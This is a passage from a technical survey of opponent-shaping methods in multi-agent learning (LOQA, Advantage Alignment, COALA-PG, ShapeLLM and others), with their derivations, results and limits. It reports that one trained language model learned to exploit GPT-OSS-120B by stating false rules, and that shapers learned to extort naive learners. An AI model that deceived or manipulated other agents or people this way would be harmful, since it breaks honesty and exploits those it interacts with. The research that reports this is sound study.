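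Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA mainly in self-play, but also against stored past versions of the agent. In a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, it learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one GPU. After longer training, the agents encountered almost only cooperation and became less likely to retaliate. In the 3×3 Coin Game, two LOQA agents averaged a reward of about 0.3 per move, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation. Against a co-player that takes every coin, LOQA averaged −0.05.

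LOQA trained faster than M-FOS on this board, but there is no clear evidence that it needed fewer samples. According to the settings in its paper's appendix, LOQA trained for 6,000 updates on 512 games of 50 moves each, or about 154 million moves. M-FOS used about 8 million episodes of 16 moves in its original experiments, or about 131 million moves. The two methods learned different things, however, since M-FOS had to shape a co-player over 16 learning steps.

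### The Coin Game on larger boards

Aghajohari and colleagues also trained LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on boards from 3×3 to 7×7. On a larger board, an agent needs more moves to reach a coin or retaliate for a theft, so it is less likely to discover reciprocity by chance. Two players and one coin of either colour can be arranged in 1,458 ways on the smallest board and 235,298 ways on the largest.

They set three thresholds, each with two requirements. Agents had to earn enough with each other, which rules out constant defection, and lose little enough to a constant defector, which rules out unconditional cooperation. To make boards comparable, they multiplied the average reward by the greatest possible distance to a coin.

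| Minimum score | Weak threshold | Medium threshold | Strong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| With each other | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Against a constant defector | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

All three LOQA runs passed the strong threshold on boards up to 6×6, and two passed it on the 7×7 board. No POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any board larger than 3×3. LOQA also reached the thresholds at least ten times faster than the other methods.

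However, these speeds are based on wall-clock time, so they don't show how the number of samples grows with the size of the board. Each method had only three runs per board. Aghajohari and colleagues used the settings from the public code for POLA and M-FOS on every board. They didn't retune LOQA for each board either, but they raised its batch size to 2,048 for this experiment to reduce noise. M-FOS might do better on a 5×5 board with settings chosen for that size.

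They also chose the strong threshold knowing that LOQA earned much more than the other methods on large boards. The threshold isn't especially demanding, since full cooperation on the 3×3 board corresponds to about 0.7 on the same scale. The test rewards reciprocity, whereas M-FOS learns to influence a co-player over many episodes. In the Best Response Shaping paper, much the same group had called M-FOS "not comparable" with a method that learns a single policy.

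### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues reduced LOQA's extra term to a product of two advantages. They assumed that each agent learns to maximise its own return and that the co-player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ₂).

1. Under the softmax rule, ∇ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ) equals β∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) minus a correction that is the same for all of the co-player's actions. The correction cancels out on average, because A₁ averages to zero over the possible actions.
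2. Q₂ consists of an immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Leaving aside the shaper's simultaneous move, the shaper affects Q₂ only through its later actions, so ∇Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) = E[ Σₖ>ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ A₂(k) ∇ log π₁(aₖ | sₖ) ], where A₂ is the co-player's advantage.
3. Substituting this into LOQA's gradient pairs each of the shaper's advantages with all of the co-player's later ones. We can then collect the terms that belong to the same action of the shaper.

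The result is

β · E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Σₖ<ₜ A₁(k) ) A₂(t) ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ].

An agent can therefore use an ordinary policy gradient method and simply replace its advantage with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + β · ( Σₖ<ₜ A₁(k) ) · A₂(t).

The published formula contains extra factors of γ that give older advantages less weight. Duque and colleagues' implementation instead divides the undiscounted sum by t + 1, which they found worked better.

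The sum measures how well things have gone for the shaper so far, and A₂(t) measures how good the latest outcome is for the co-player. Their signs determine whether the added term raises or lowers the probability of the shaper's latest action.

| Shaper's past advantages | Co-player's present advantage | Effect on the shaper's action | Name given by Duque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More probable | Cooperative |
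| Positive | Negative | Less probable | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less probable | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More probable | Spiteful |

Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round. The advantage of an outcome is its payoff minus the average payoff of −1.5. Over the previous round alone, the shaper's past advantage averages +1 if the co-player cooperated and −1 if it defected. The co-player's present advantage averages +1 if the shaper now cooperates and −1 if it defects.

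After the co-player cooperates, the added term is therefore β for cooperating and −β for defecting. After the co-player defects, the signs reverse. The shaper's own advantage is −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting. If β is above 0.5, the updates favour cooperating after the co-player cooperates and defecting after it defects, which is tit-for-tat.

### Three theorems and their limits

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as theirs, except that LOQA multiplies each past advantage by 1 − π₂(bₖ | sₖ). LOQA therefore gives more weight to time steps where the co-player's action was unlikely under the model.

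Another theorem states that LOLA's update also contains products of the two players' advantages, under a strong assumption about how the co-player's policy is parameterized. The published proof has two errors. LOLA differentiates the co-player's anticipated step and treats the shaper's gain from that step as fixed, but the proof does the reverse. The proof also drops some terms when it rearranges a double sum. Differentiating the correct factor still produces products of the two advantages, but the theorem's exact formula doesn't follow.

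According to the last theorem, Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. If both players play best responses, each action they use has an advantage of zero, so the added term is also zero. This argument works when neither player randomises. At an equilibrium with random moves, an action's advantage is zero only on average over the other player's moves. The formula uses the advantage of each particular outcome, so the added term can still change the policies.

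Permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method can't get two agents to cooperate once they always defect. It has to steer them towards reciprocity earlier in training.

### Negotiation and shared apples

In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, and in the Coin Game it performed about as well as LOQA. Duque and colleagues then tried games that would be difficult for LOQA. In one, two agents divide items by each claiming any amount from 0 to 5, including fractions, so LOQA would need an integral over all possible claims.

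Agents trained with ordinary PPO claimed as much of everything as they could. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards shared well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents shared with each other and resisted exploitation. But training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues reported the best version from each run instead of the last.

Their largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents each see a small part of the world as an image and eat apples from six bushes. An apple grows back only if other apples are nearby, so eating too quickly destroys the supply. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. The score is the average reward of the five copies, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a greedy baseline scores 1.

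The best of ten Advantage Alignment runs averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and no other method scored above 0.94. Choosing the best of ten runs follows the protocol of a competition held in this environment, but it gives little information about how a typical run would perform.

The behaviour depended heavily on β. At β = 0.5, most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible. At 1, each agent guarded a bush and ate with moderate restraint, which gave the best score. At 2, the agents rotated between bushes and left some apples on each. This strategy earned the most for the group but did badly when greedy agents were present.

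With more than two players, the formula multiplies the sum of the shaper's past advantages by the sum of all the co-players' present advantages. Each co-player's advantage is multiplied by the same past total, so the added term can't favour rewarding one co-player while punishing another.

### Training language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play with an ordinary policy gradient method. All the models ended up playing greedily, although some had cooperated more at the start.

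They used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with neutral labels for the actions so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second, called Split No-Comm, the players divide three kinds of items whose values are public. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the players must exchange messages before they claim coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each of the ten coins at 10, while the other values them at 1.

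If the player with the winning hand always gets all the coins, each player averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, they split the coins and average 27.5. The table shows how the trained models did when playing copies of themselves. The figure for the prisoner's dilemma comes from three runs, and the others come from eight.

| Game | Both greedy | Advantage Alignment | Full cooperation |
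|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs became greedy. If those two earned 27.5 points each, the other six averaged about 46. Advantage Alignment lost slightly to greedy models, scoring 26.2 points to their 30.0. It also somewhat exploited models that cooperated unconditionally, scoring 44.9 points to their 37.1.

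Piche and colleagues then froze the trained models and trained a new model against them with the ordinary method. The new model couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate. When trained against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort instead, it learned to exploit that model, in part by making false statements about the rules. For example, it stated that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins.

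When Piche and colleagues set β to 0, every run became greedy, so the alignment term was necessary, but it wasn't always sufficient. Without a store of past versions to train against, the models became greedy in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, the models stopped improving unless returns were compared only between games with the same random hands, which removes the effect of luck. Setting β too high causes a different problem. Two negative advantages have a positive product, as the table of signs shows, so an agent can increase the alignment term by doing badly itself.

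The method may not transfer easily to other models. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text. Even with Qwen, each run of this game took about 48 hours on an H100 GPU.

### Companies and investors

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk, which benefits all of them, and investors choose which companies to fund.

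The original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Even enormous rewards to investors for supporting green companies hardly changed the outcome. The study therefore made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. It also proves, for a simplified version, that there is a range of effectiveness in which such spending reduces a company's own capital but can increase the companies' combined capital.

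In this modified simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with green incentives. It reached about the same final climate risk with much less spending, because companies shared the cost and spent mainly when the risk was rising. In a separate test with ten runs per setting, agents that trained on summed rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still found good outcomes with up to ten agents.

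The comparison has two weaknesses. Advantage Alignment used one shared network for all companies and another for all investors, while the main PPO agents had separate networks. Sharing helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO, so the study used the better version of each. This makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from shaping. The study also didn't test any earlier shaping methods. It excluded M-FOS and Best Response Shaping as too computationally demanding, and LOQA because the game has continuous actions.

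The study also suggests why Advantage Alignment tends to find cooperative outcomes. Agents estimate their advantages with a critic, a network that predicts returns. While the policies are improving, the critic lags behind and underestimates returns, so the estimated advantages are positive on average. The sum of past advantages is then usually positive, so the added term favours actions that benefit the other agents. In the extreme case, this is the same as training on summed rewards. The effect fades as the critic catches up.

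This would explain how agents avoid defection early in training, before the added term vanishes. But the argument holds only if returns are rising. When two agents move from random play to mutual defection, their returns fall, so a critic that lags would overestimate them, which would reverse the bias.

### What the shaper gives up

In the ten-step example, the shaper did best by playing tit-for-tat seven times and then defecting three times. The methods in this section can't find such a plan because they don't represent how far the co-player's learning has progressed. They also can't exploit a slow learner, because they assume the co-player has already adapted. In matching pennies, M-FOS did exploit this delay, winning about 0.2 points per round by staying one step ahead of a naive learner.

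*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) points out that LOQA had only been shown to shape other LOQA agents in self-play. The paper's method gives the agent an extra reward for moving the co-player's action values in the right direction, and is meant to shape different kinds of learners over several episodes. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models that keep track of a co-player's learning in another way, by remembering past episodes.

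The softmax assumption also restricts which co-players the shaper can influence. Aghajohari and colleagues state that LOQA can't shape a co-player that doesn't act on its action values. The simplest example is a program that always defects. The shaper can limit its losses by defecting in return, but no change in its policy will make the program cooperate. A co-player may also care about its returns but misjudge them, for instance because it has seldom seen the shaper retaliate. The shaper's model would then predict a change in behaviour that doesn't happen.

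Unlike M-FOS, LOQA and Advantage Alignment also require the shaper to know the co-player's rewards, which it needs to estimate the co-player's action values or advantages. This is easy in self-play, and Piche and colleagues note that the model doesn't need the information after training. But the rewards may be unknown when the co-player is a person or another company's system. The LessWrong essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* adds that a shaper can't easily check whether its estimates are accurate, especially if the co-player is more capable or has private information. If every agent kept a separate estimate for every other agent, the number of estimates would grow with the square of the number of agents.

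## Sequence models that remember earlier learning steps, since 2024

A shaper without access to its co-player's parameters or rewards can still look for signs of learning in past play, but there are too many possible histories of play to learn a separate response to each. SHAPER compressed the history into the memory of a recurrent network, which Khan and colleagues trained with evolution strategies. These strategies score whole networks and do not show which moves helped. Since 2024, researchers have trained sequence models (networks that process a long series of inputs in order) with methods that assign credit to individual moves.

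### Crediting a single move

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a policy gradient for a shaper that remembers all its earlier inner episodes with the current co-player. The co-player plays B games in parallel and then updates on all of them together. A copy of the shaper plays in each game and sees only the record of that game. The shaper's parameters change only after a whole meta-episode.

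For any move, let N be the shaper's reward from that move to the end of the current inner episode, in the same game. Let F be its total reward from all later inner episodes, averaged over the B games. The gradient of the shaper's average return per game is

∇J = E[ Σ (N/B + F) ∇ log π(a | h) ],

where the sum covers every move a in every game, and h is the record of that game since the start of the meta-episode.

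The formula follows from the ordinary policy gradient, which credits each move with the average of all later rewards over the B games. The games influence each other only through the co-player's update. Until then, a move in one game can't affect the rewards in the others, so those rewards cancel out on average, leaving N/B. After the update, the move may have affected every game, so F includes them all.

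M-FOS uses N + F instead, according to Meulemans and colleagues, who reconstructed its rule from the published code. Suppose B is 16, and that by defecting at some point in all 16 games the shaper would gain 1 point per game now but lose 3 points per game later, so it should cooperate. Defecting in only one game gains 1 point there and has about a sixteenth of the effect on the co-player's update, so it reduces the shaper's later score by about 3/16 of a point per game. M-FOS compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 3/16 and learns to defect, whereas COALA-PG compares 1/16 with 3/16 and learns to cooperate. With M-FOS's rule, the shaper would cooperate only if the later loss were more than 16 times the immediate gain.

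This problem doesn't affect M-FOS's results in the prisoner's dilemma, where Lu and colleagues calculated returns exactly, without a batch. In the Coin Game, however, they used batches of 512 games. The same imbalance there supports Khan and colleagues' suspicion that a high score in that game partly reflects skill at collecting coins. Evolution strategies avoid the problem because each candidate network plays all the games in a batch, so its score reflects its full effect on the co-player. This may be another reason M-FOS did better with evolution strategies than with PPO in the grid prisoner's dilemma.

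COALA-PG needs no derivative through the co-player's update and no access to its parameters. But the training program must be given the batch size, when the co-player updates, and whether the co-player is a naive learner or another shaper. The co-player's type matters because when two shapers play each other, neither updates during a meta-episode, so their parallel games are independent and the ordinary policy gradient is correct. The shaper's network doesn't receive this information and must infer the type of co-player from play.

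### COALA-PG in play

Meulemans and colleagues used a single-layer, 32-unit version of Hawk, a recurrent network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record. In the prisoner's dilemma, each meta-episode had 20 inner episodes of 10 rounds, with 16 games in parallel and a learning step after each inner episode. Because 200 rounds allow about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, the network has to learn a compact summary. The summary may leave out something that matters, but gradient training tends to keep whatever raises the return.

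Against naive learners, COALA-PG earned considerably more than two other rules tested on the same network, M-FOS's rule and one that ignored the batch and treated each game separately. The shaper trained with COALA-PG seldom defected early in the meta-episode, while the naive learner was becoming more cooperative, and then exploited the learner towards the end, much like the best plan in the ten-step example. With the other two rules, which performed identically, the shaper defected from the start.

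In a second experiment by Meulemans and colleagues, each of four shapers met naive learners in 75% of its meta-episodes and other shapers in the rest. Shapers trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, but those trained with M-FOS's rule ended up defecting. Training the two kinds together led the M-FOS shapers to cooperate too. COALA-PG and M-FOS shapers then averaged 0.850 and 0.853 per round, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

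Another test of COALA-PG used CleanUp-lite, in which two players share a small grid with a river and an orchard. Apples are worth 1 point each and grow faster when the river is cleaner. Each player would prefer the other to do the cleaning, and each can zap the other, freezing it for five moves. Against naive learners, shapers trained with COALA-PG earned more than those trained with other rules, were zapped less and left more of the cleaning to their co-players. The naive learners also earned more when playing with COALA-PG shapers than with the others. In mixed groups, COALA-PG shapers zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly than shapers trained with other rules. The meta-episodes had 100 inner episodes against naive learners alone, but only five in the mixed groups.

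### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also studied why shapers cooperate. They trained memory-one policies in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. A shaper that trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when it began by always defecting. Its policies were close to Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies, whereas random policies were not.

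When two such extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Two fixed extortionate strategies get only the payoff of mutual defection, as shown earlier, but either player can do better by changing strategy. Suppose player X enforces χ = 3. Player Y then gets a quarter of the players' joint gain over mutual defection. With the payoffs used in this report, that gain is 2 points per round if both cooperate, 1 point if only one does and 0 if both defect. Y can therefore improve on permanent defection by sometimes cooperating, although X gains more from this. If Y is also an extortioner, X has the same reason to cooperate, so gradient learning moves both towards cooperation.

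This account also explains why the mixed groups needed naive learners. In a group of shapers that always defect, no shaper can gain by changing its policy slightly. If some co-players are naive learners, a shaper gains by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its co-player cooperated, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium. In 32 runs with exact gradients, mixed groups typically learned to cooperate, while groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. The COALA-PG shapers failed to cooperate when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from their group.

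The account also fits the results for M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after the full training schedule, which includes both kinds of co-player, but not after training only against naive learners.

LOLA combines the two influences differently, because its imagined naive learner starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. After one or a few imagined updates, this learner still resembles the other agent, so a LOLA agent learns both to shape a learner and to respond to another shaper. After many updates, the learner no longer resembles the other agent, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents that looked ahead between 1 and 20 updates. Those that looked a few updates ahead cooperated, while those that looked further ahead earned much less. A policy from the 20-update version successfully extorted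 a new naive learner, so these agents had learned to shape and failed only with each other. Mixing in the ordinary gradient against the other agent's actual policy improved their results. A longer horizon can therefore make cooperation between shapers less likely, even without sampling error.

### Adaptation within an episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the naive learners and the meta-episodes in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained recurrent networks with 128 memory units on single 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another network in training and half against a memory-one strategy with five random probabilities. The networks were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

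To do well against the random strategies, a network has to learn during the game how its co-player responds and exploit those responses. This is in-context learning, in which changes in memory alter the network's behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. According to Weis and colleagues, this adaptation replaces the naive learner's updates. A network that anticipates its co-player's adaptation can extort it. Two networks that learn to extort each other then move towards cooperation, as in the earlier account.

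They used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. To choose a move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action. It then picks action a with probability proportional to

p(a | h) · exp(βQ(h, a)),

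where p is the network's prediction of its own next action from the record h, and β controls how strongly the simulated returns affect the choice. The network then retrains on all the games so far, so its predictions come to include the improved behaviour.

Both methods led to cooperation between the networks in the mixed pool, but two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues gave each network its co-player's identity at the start, including the probabilities of any random strategy, so the network no longer had to infer anything from play. In the other, they removed the random strategies from the pool. With PPI, this also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so it didn't isolate the effect of the pool. But A2C, which had no such initial training, also ended in defection.

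Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time. A network trained only against random strategies learned to adapt to its co-player within a game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to take the larger share of the reward, averaging about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, on the same scale as before. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, the PPI pairs learned to cooperate. The A2C pairs also cooperated at first, but some later returned to mutual defection. This weakens the evidence for the last step, although A2C reached cooperation in the full mixed pool. Continued play against random strategies may stabilise cooperation by forcing the networks to remain adaptable.

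The method avoids the problem of remembering many learning steps because no parameters change during a game. The record of the game can also be compressed. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of outcomes over 100 rounds, but a network can infer a memory-one strategy from the number of times the co-player cooperated and defected after each of the four outcomes. There are at most about 24 billion such tables of counts, and their number grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of rounds. The counts are sufficient only for the fixed strategies, because a co-player that is another network may respond to the order of events.

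Unlike M-FOS or COALA-PG shapers, the networks also don't account for how their play will affect each other's next parameter update. Each is trained as if the other's parameters were fixed, although both networks change during training. Weis and colleagues tested the method only in the prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't clear whether random strategies would provide a useful variety of co-players in games where most random behaviour achieves nothing.

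### Language models with a running count

Garcia Segura and colleagues kept explicit learning steps but used a hand-designed summary of past play. The prompt in their method, ShapeLLM, contains the last pair of moves as history and, as context, a running count of outcomes since the start of the meta-episode, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The prompt therefore hardly grows with the number of episodes.

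Over a meta-episode of five 20-round episodes, the four counts can take 176,851 combinations, compared with about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and the number of combinations grows only as the cube of the number of rounds. However, the counts leave out the order of play, so a co-player that cooperated early and defects now can produce the same counts as one that defected early and cooperates now.

Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, and both trained with PPO. They chose each move by producing a single token. The table shows average rewards per round in 100 games after training, from five runs with a shaper. In these games, the shaper was trained to maximise its own reward.

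| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The shaper came close to the highest possible reward in all three games (4, 1 and 3). The results were similar whether the co-player's initial probability of choosing the first action was about 25%, 50% or 75%. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and co-players, so these tests don't show that one set of settings works for all of them.

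The near-total exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma may be due to the co-player's lack of exploration as well as the shaper's continuing influence. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the co-player kept cooperating, and finally reduced it again. A policy gradient learner that cooperates in almost every round has little experience of defecting, so it may not discover that defection would now earn it a higher reward.

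Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone explained the shaper's advantage. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended up defecting. In Chicken, the better-informed learner at first seemed to gain an advantage, but this disappeared when the researchers relabeled the actions, which changed the co-player's initial policy. The learner's counts reset after every episode, unlike the shaper's, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from the effect of training to maximize return over several episodes.

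The cooperation experiments used Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, two games in which the shaper had nothing to gain from exploitation. The modified dilemma paid the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and left the co-player's payoffs unchanged.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
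| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Without a shaper, 90% of Stag Hunt runs ended with both players hunting hares. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper would then do best to cooperate in every round, whatever the co-player did, and the co-player would do best to defect. The researchers didn't train two shapers against each other, so their results don't show whether selfish language-model shapers would learn to cooperate.

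Putting more of the past into a prompt doesn't reliably make language-model agents more cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents with no record of earlier rounds mostly defected and that a record of two rounds changed their behaviour considerably. Longer records then tended to reduce cooperation, because early defections could trap the agents in cycles of retaliation. Some models, however, cooperated more than 95% of the time in certain games at every record length. These results concern cooperation rather than opponent shaping, but they suggest that a shaper has to learn which past events to ignore.

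### Attempts to reproduce and extend the results

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce COALA-PG in 2026, rebuilding it from the paper because there was no published code. Their version shaped naive learners, scoring about 1.4 against a threshold of 0.4 that they had set in advance. It did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups, scoring 0.035 on a measure where they required 0.5. A second attempt with the number of optimiser steps given in the paper also failed. An error in the reconstruction could explain this, but cooperation between COALA-PG shapers in sampled play still lacks independent confirmation. The exact-gradient experiments don't depend on that cooperation.

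In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, the reconstruction of COALA-PG came last of nine methods. It averaged 2.02 per round against a naive learner, while M-FOS averaged 3.88. COALA-PG was at a disadvantage because M-FOS could see its co-player's exact policy, and because COALA-PG had trained on 20 inner episodes of 10 rounds but was tested on 50 episodes of 20 rounds. As with SHAPER, a memory trained on one format may not work well in another.

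DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, uses summary statistics instead of the full record. After each match, it calculates a few statistics for each of the five states of the prisoner's dilemma, such as how often the state came up and how often the co-player cooperated in it. A recurrent network with 32 memory units takes these statistics as input and outputs changes to the probabilities in DUOS's policy. Its memory lasts for the whole meta-episode, so it can track the co-player's learning without storing every move. DUOS worked less well in the Coin Game, where the learned rule could only rescale an ordinary policy gradient step. It left the step almost unchanged and behaved like a naive learner.

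### Training budgets and the number of learning steps

The papers' settings allow a rough estimate of how much play each method needed. The COALA-PG figures are for one shaper trained against naive learners. The figure for ShapeLLM assumes that each of its 200 to 300 training epochs was one meta-episode.

| Method and game | Learning steps per meta-episode | Play in training |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG, prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 123 million inner episodes of 10 rounds |
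| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite | 100 | 4.9 billion inner episodes of 64 moves |
| PPI, prisoner's dilemma | None | 0.8 million games of 100 rounds |
| ShapeLLM, matrix games | 5 | 5,000 to 7,500 inner episodes of 20 rounds |

COALA-PG learned more from its samples than M-FOS's rule did with the same network, but it still used about as many samples as SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma. PPI used far less play than A2C. If A2C's batch size counts whole games, it had played about 290 million games by a point that Weis and colleagues describe as early in training. PPI saves samples by simulating future rounds with its own network, which takes extra computation.

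ShapeLLM's small budget isn't directly comparable with those of M-FOS and COALA-PG. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe setting the players' initial policies only at the start of training, so the co-player apparently kept learning from one meta-episode to the next. The shaper therefore had to influence one co-player over a single long run, whereas those methods learn meta-policies for new co-players that start from scratch. ShapeLLM's shaper also started from a pretrained language model.

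Which method uses fewer meta-episodes can also depend on the game. Lee and colleagues compared the self-play version of DUOS with M-FOS trained on its full schedule. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS used 256,000 self-play meta-episodes and M-FOS about 2.8 million. In the Coin Game, DUOS used 243,200 and M-FOS only about 900, with 512 parallel games in each. The two methods earned nearly the same reward over a Coin Game meta-episode.

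None of these comparisons measures how the samples needed for training grow with the number of learning steps. COALA-PG's two budgets come from different games with different batch sizes, and the other methods each trained with a single number of steps. Lee and colleagues scored DUOS after 10 and 50 matches, but with a rule they had already trained on meta-episodes of 100 matches. A direct test would train the same network in the same game with, say, 5, 20 and 100 learning steps and record how much play it needed each time to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible return.
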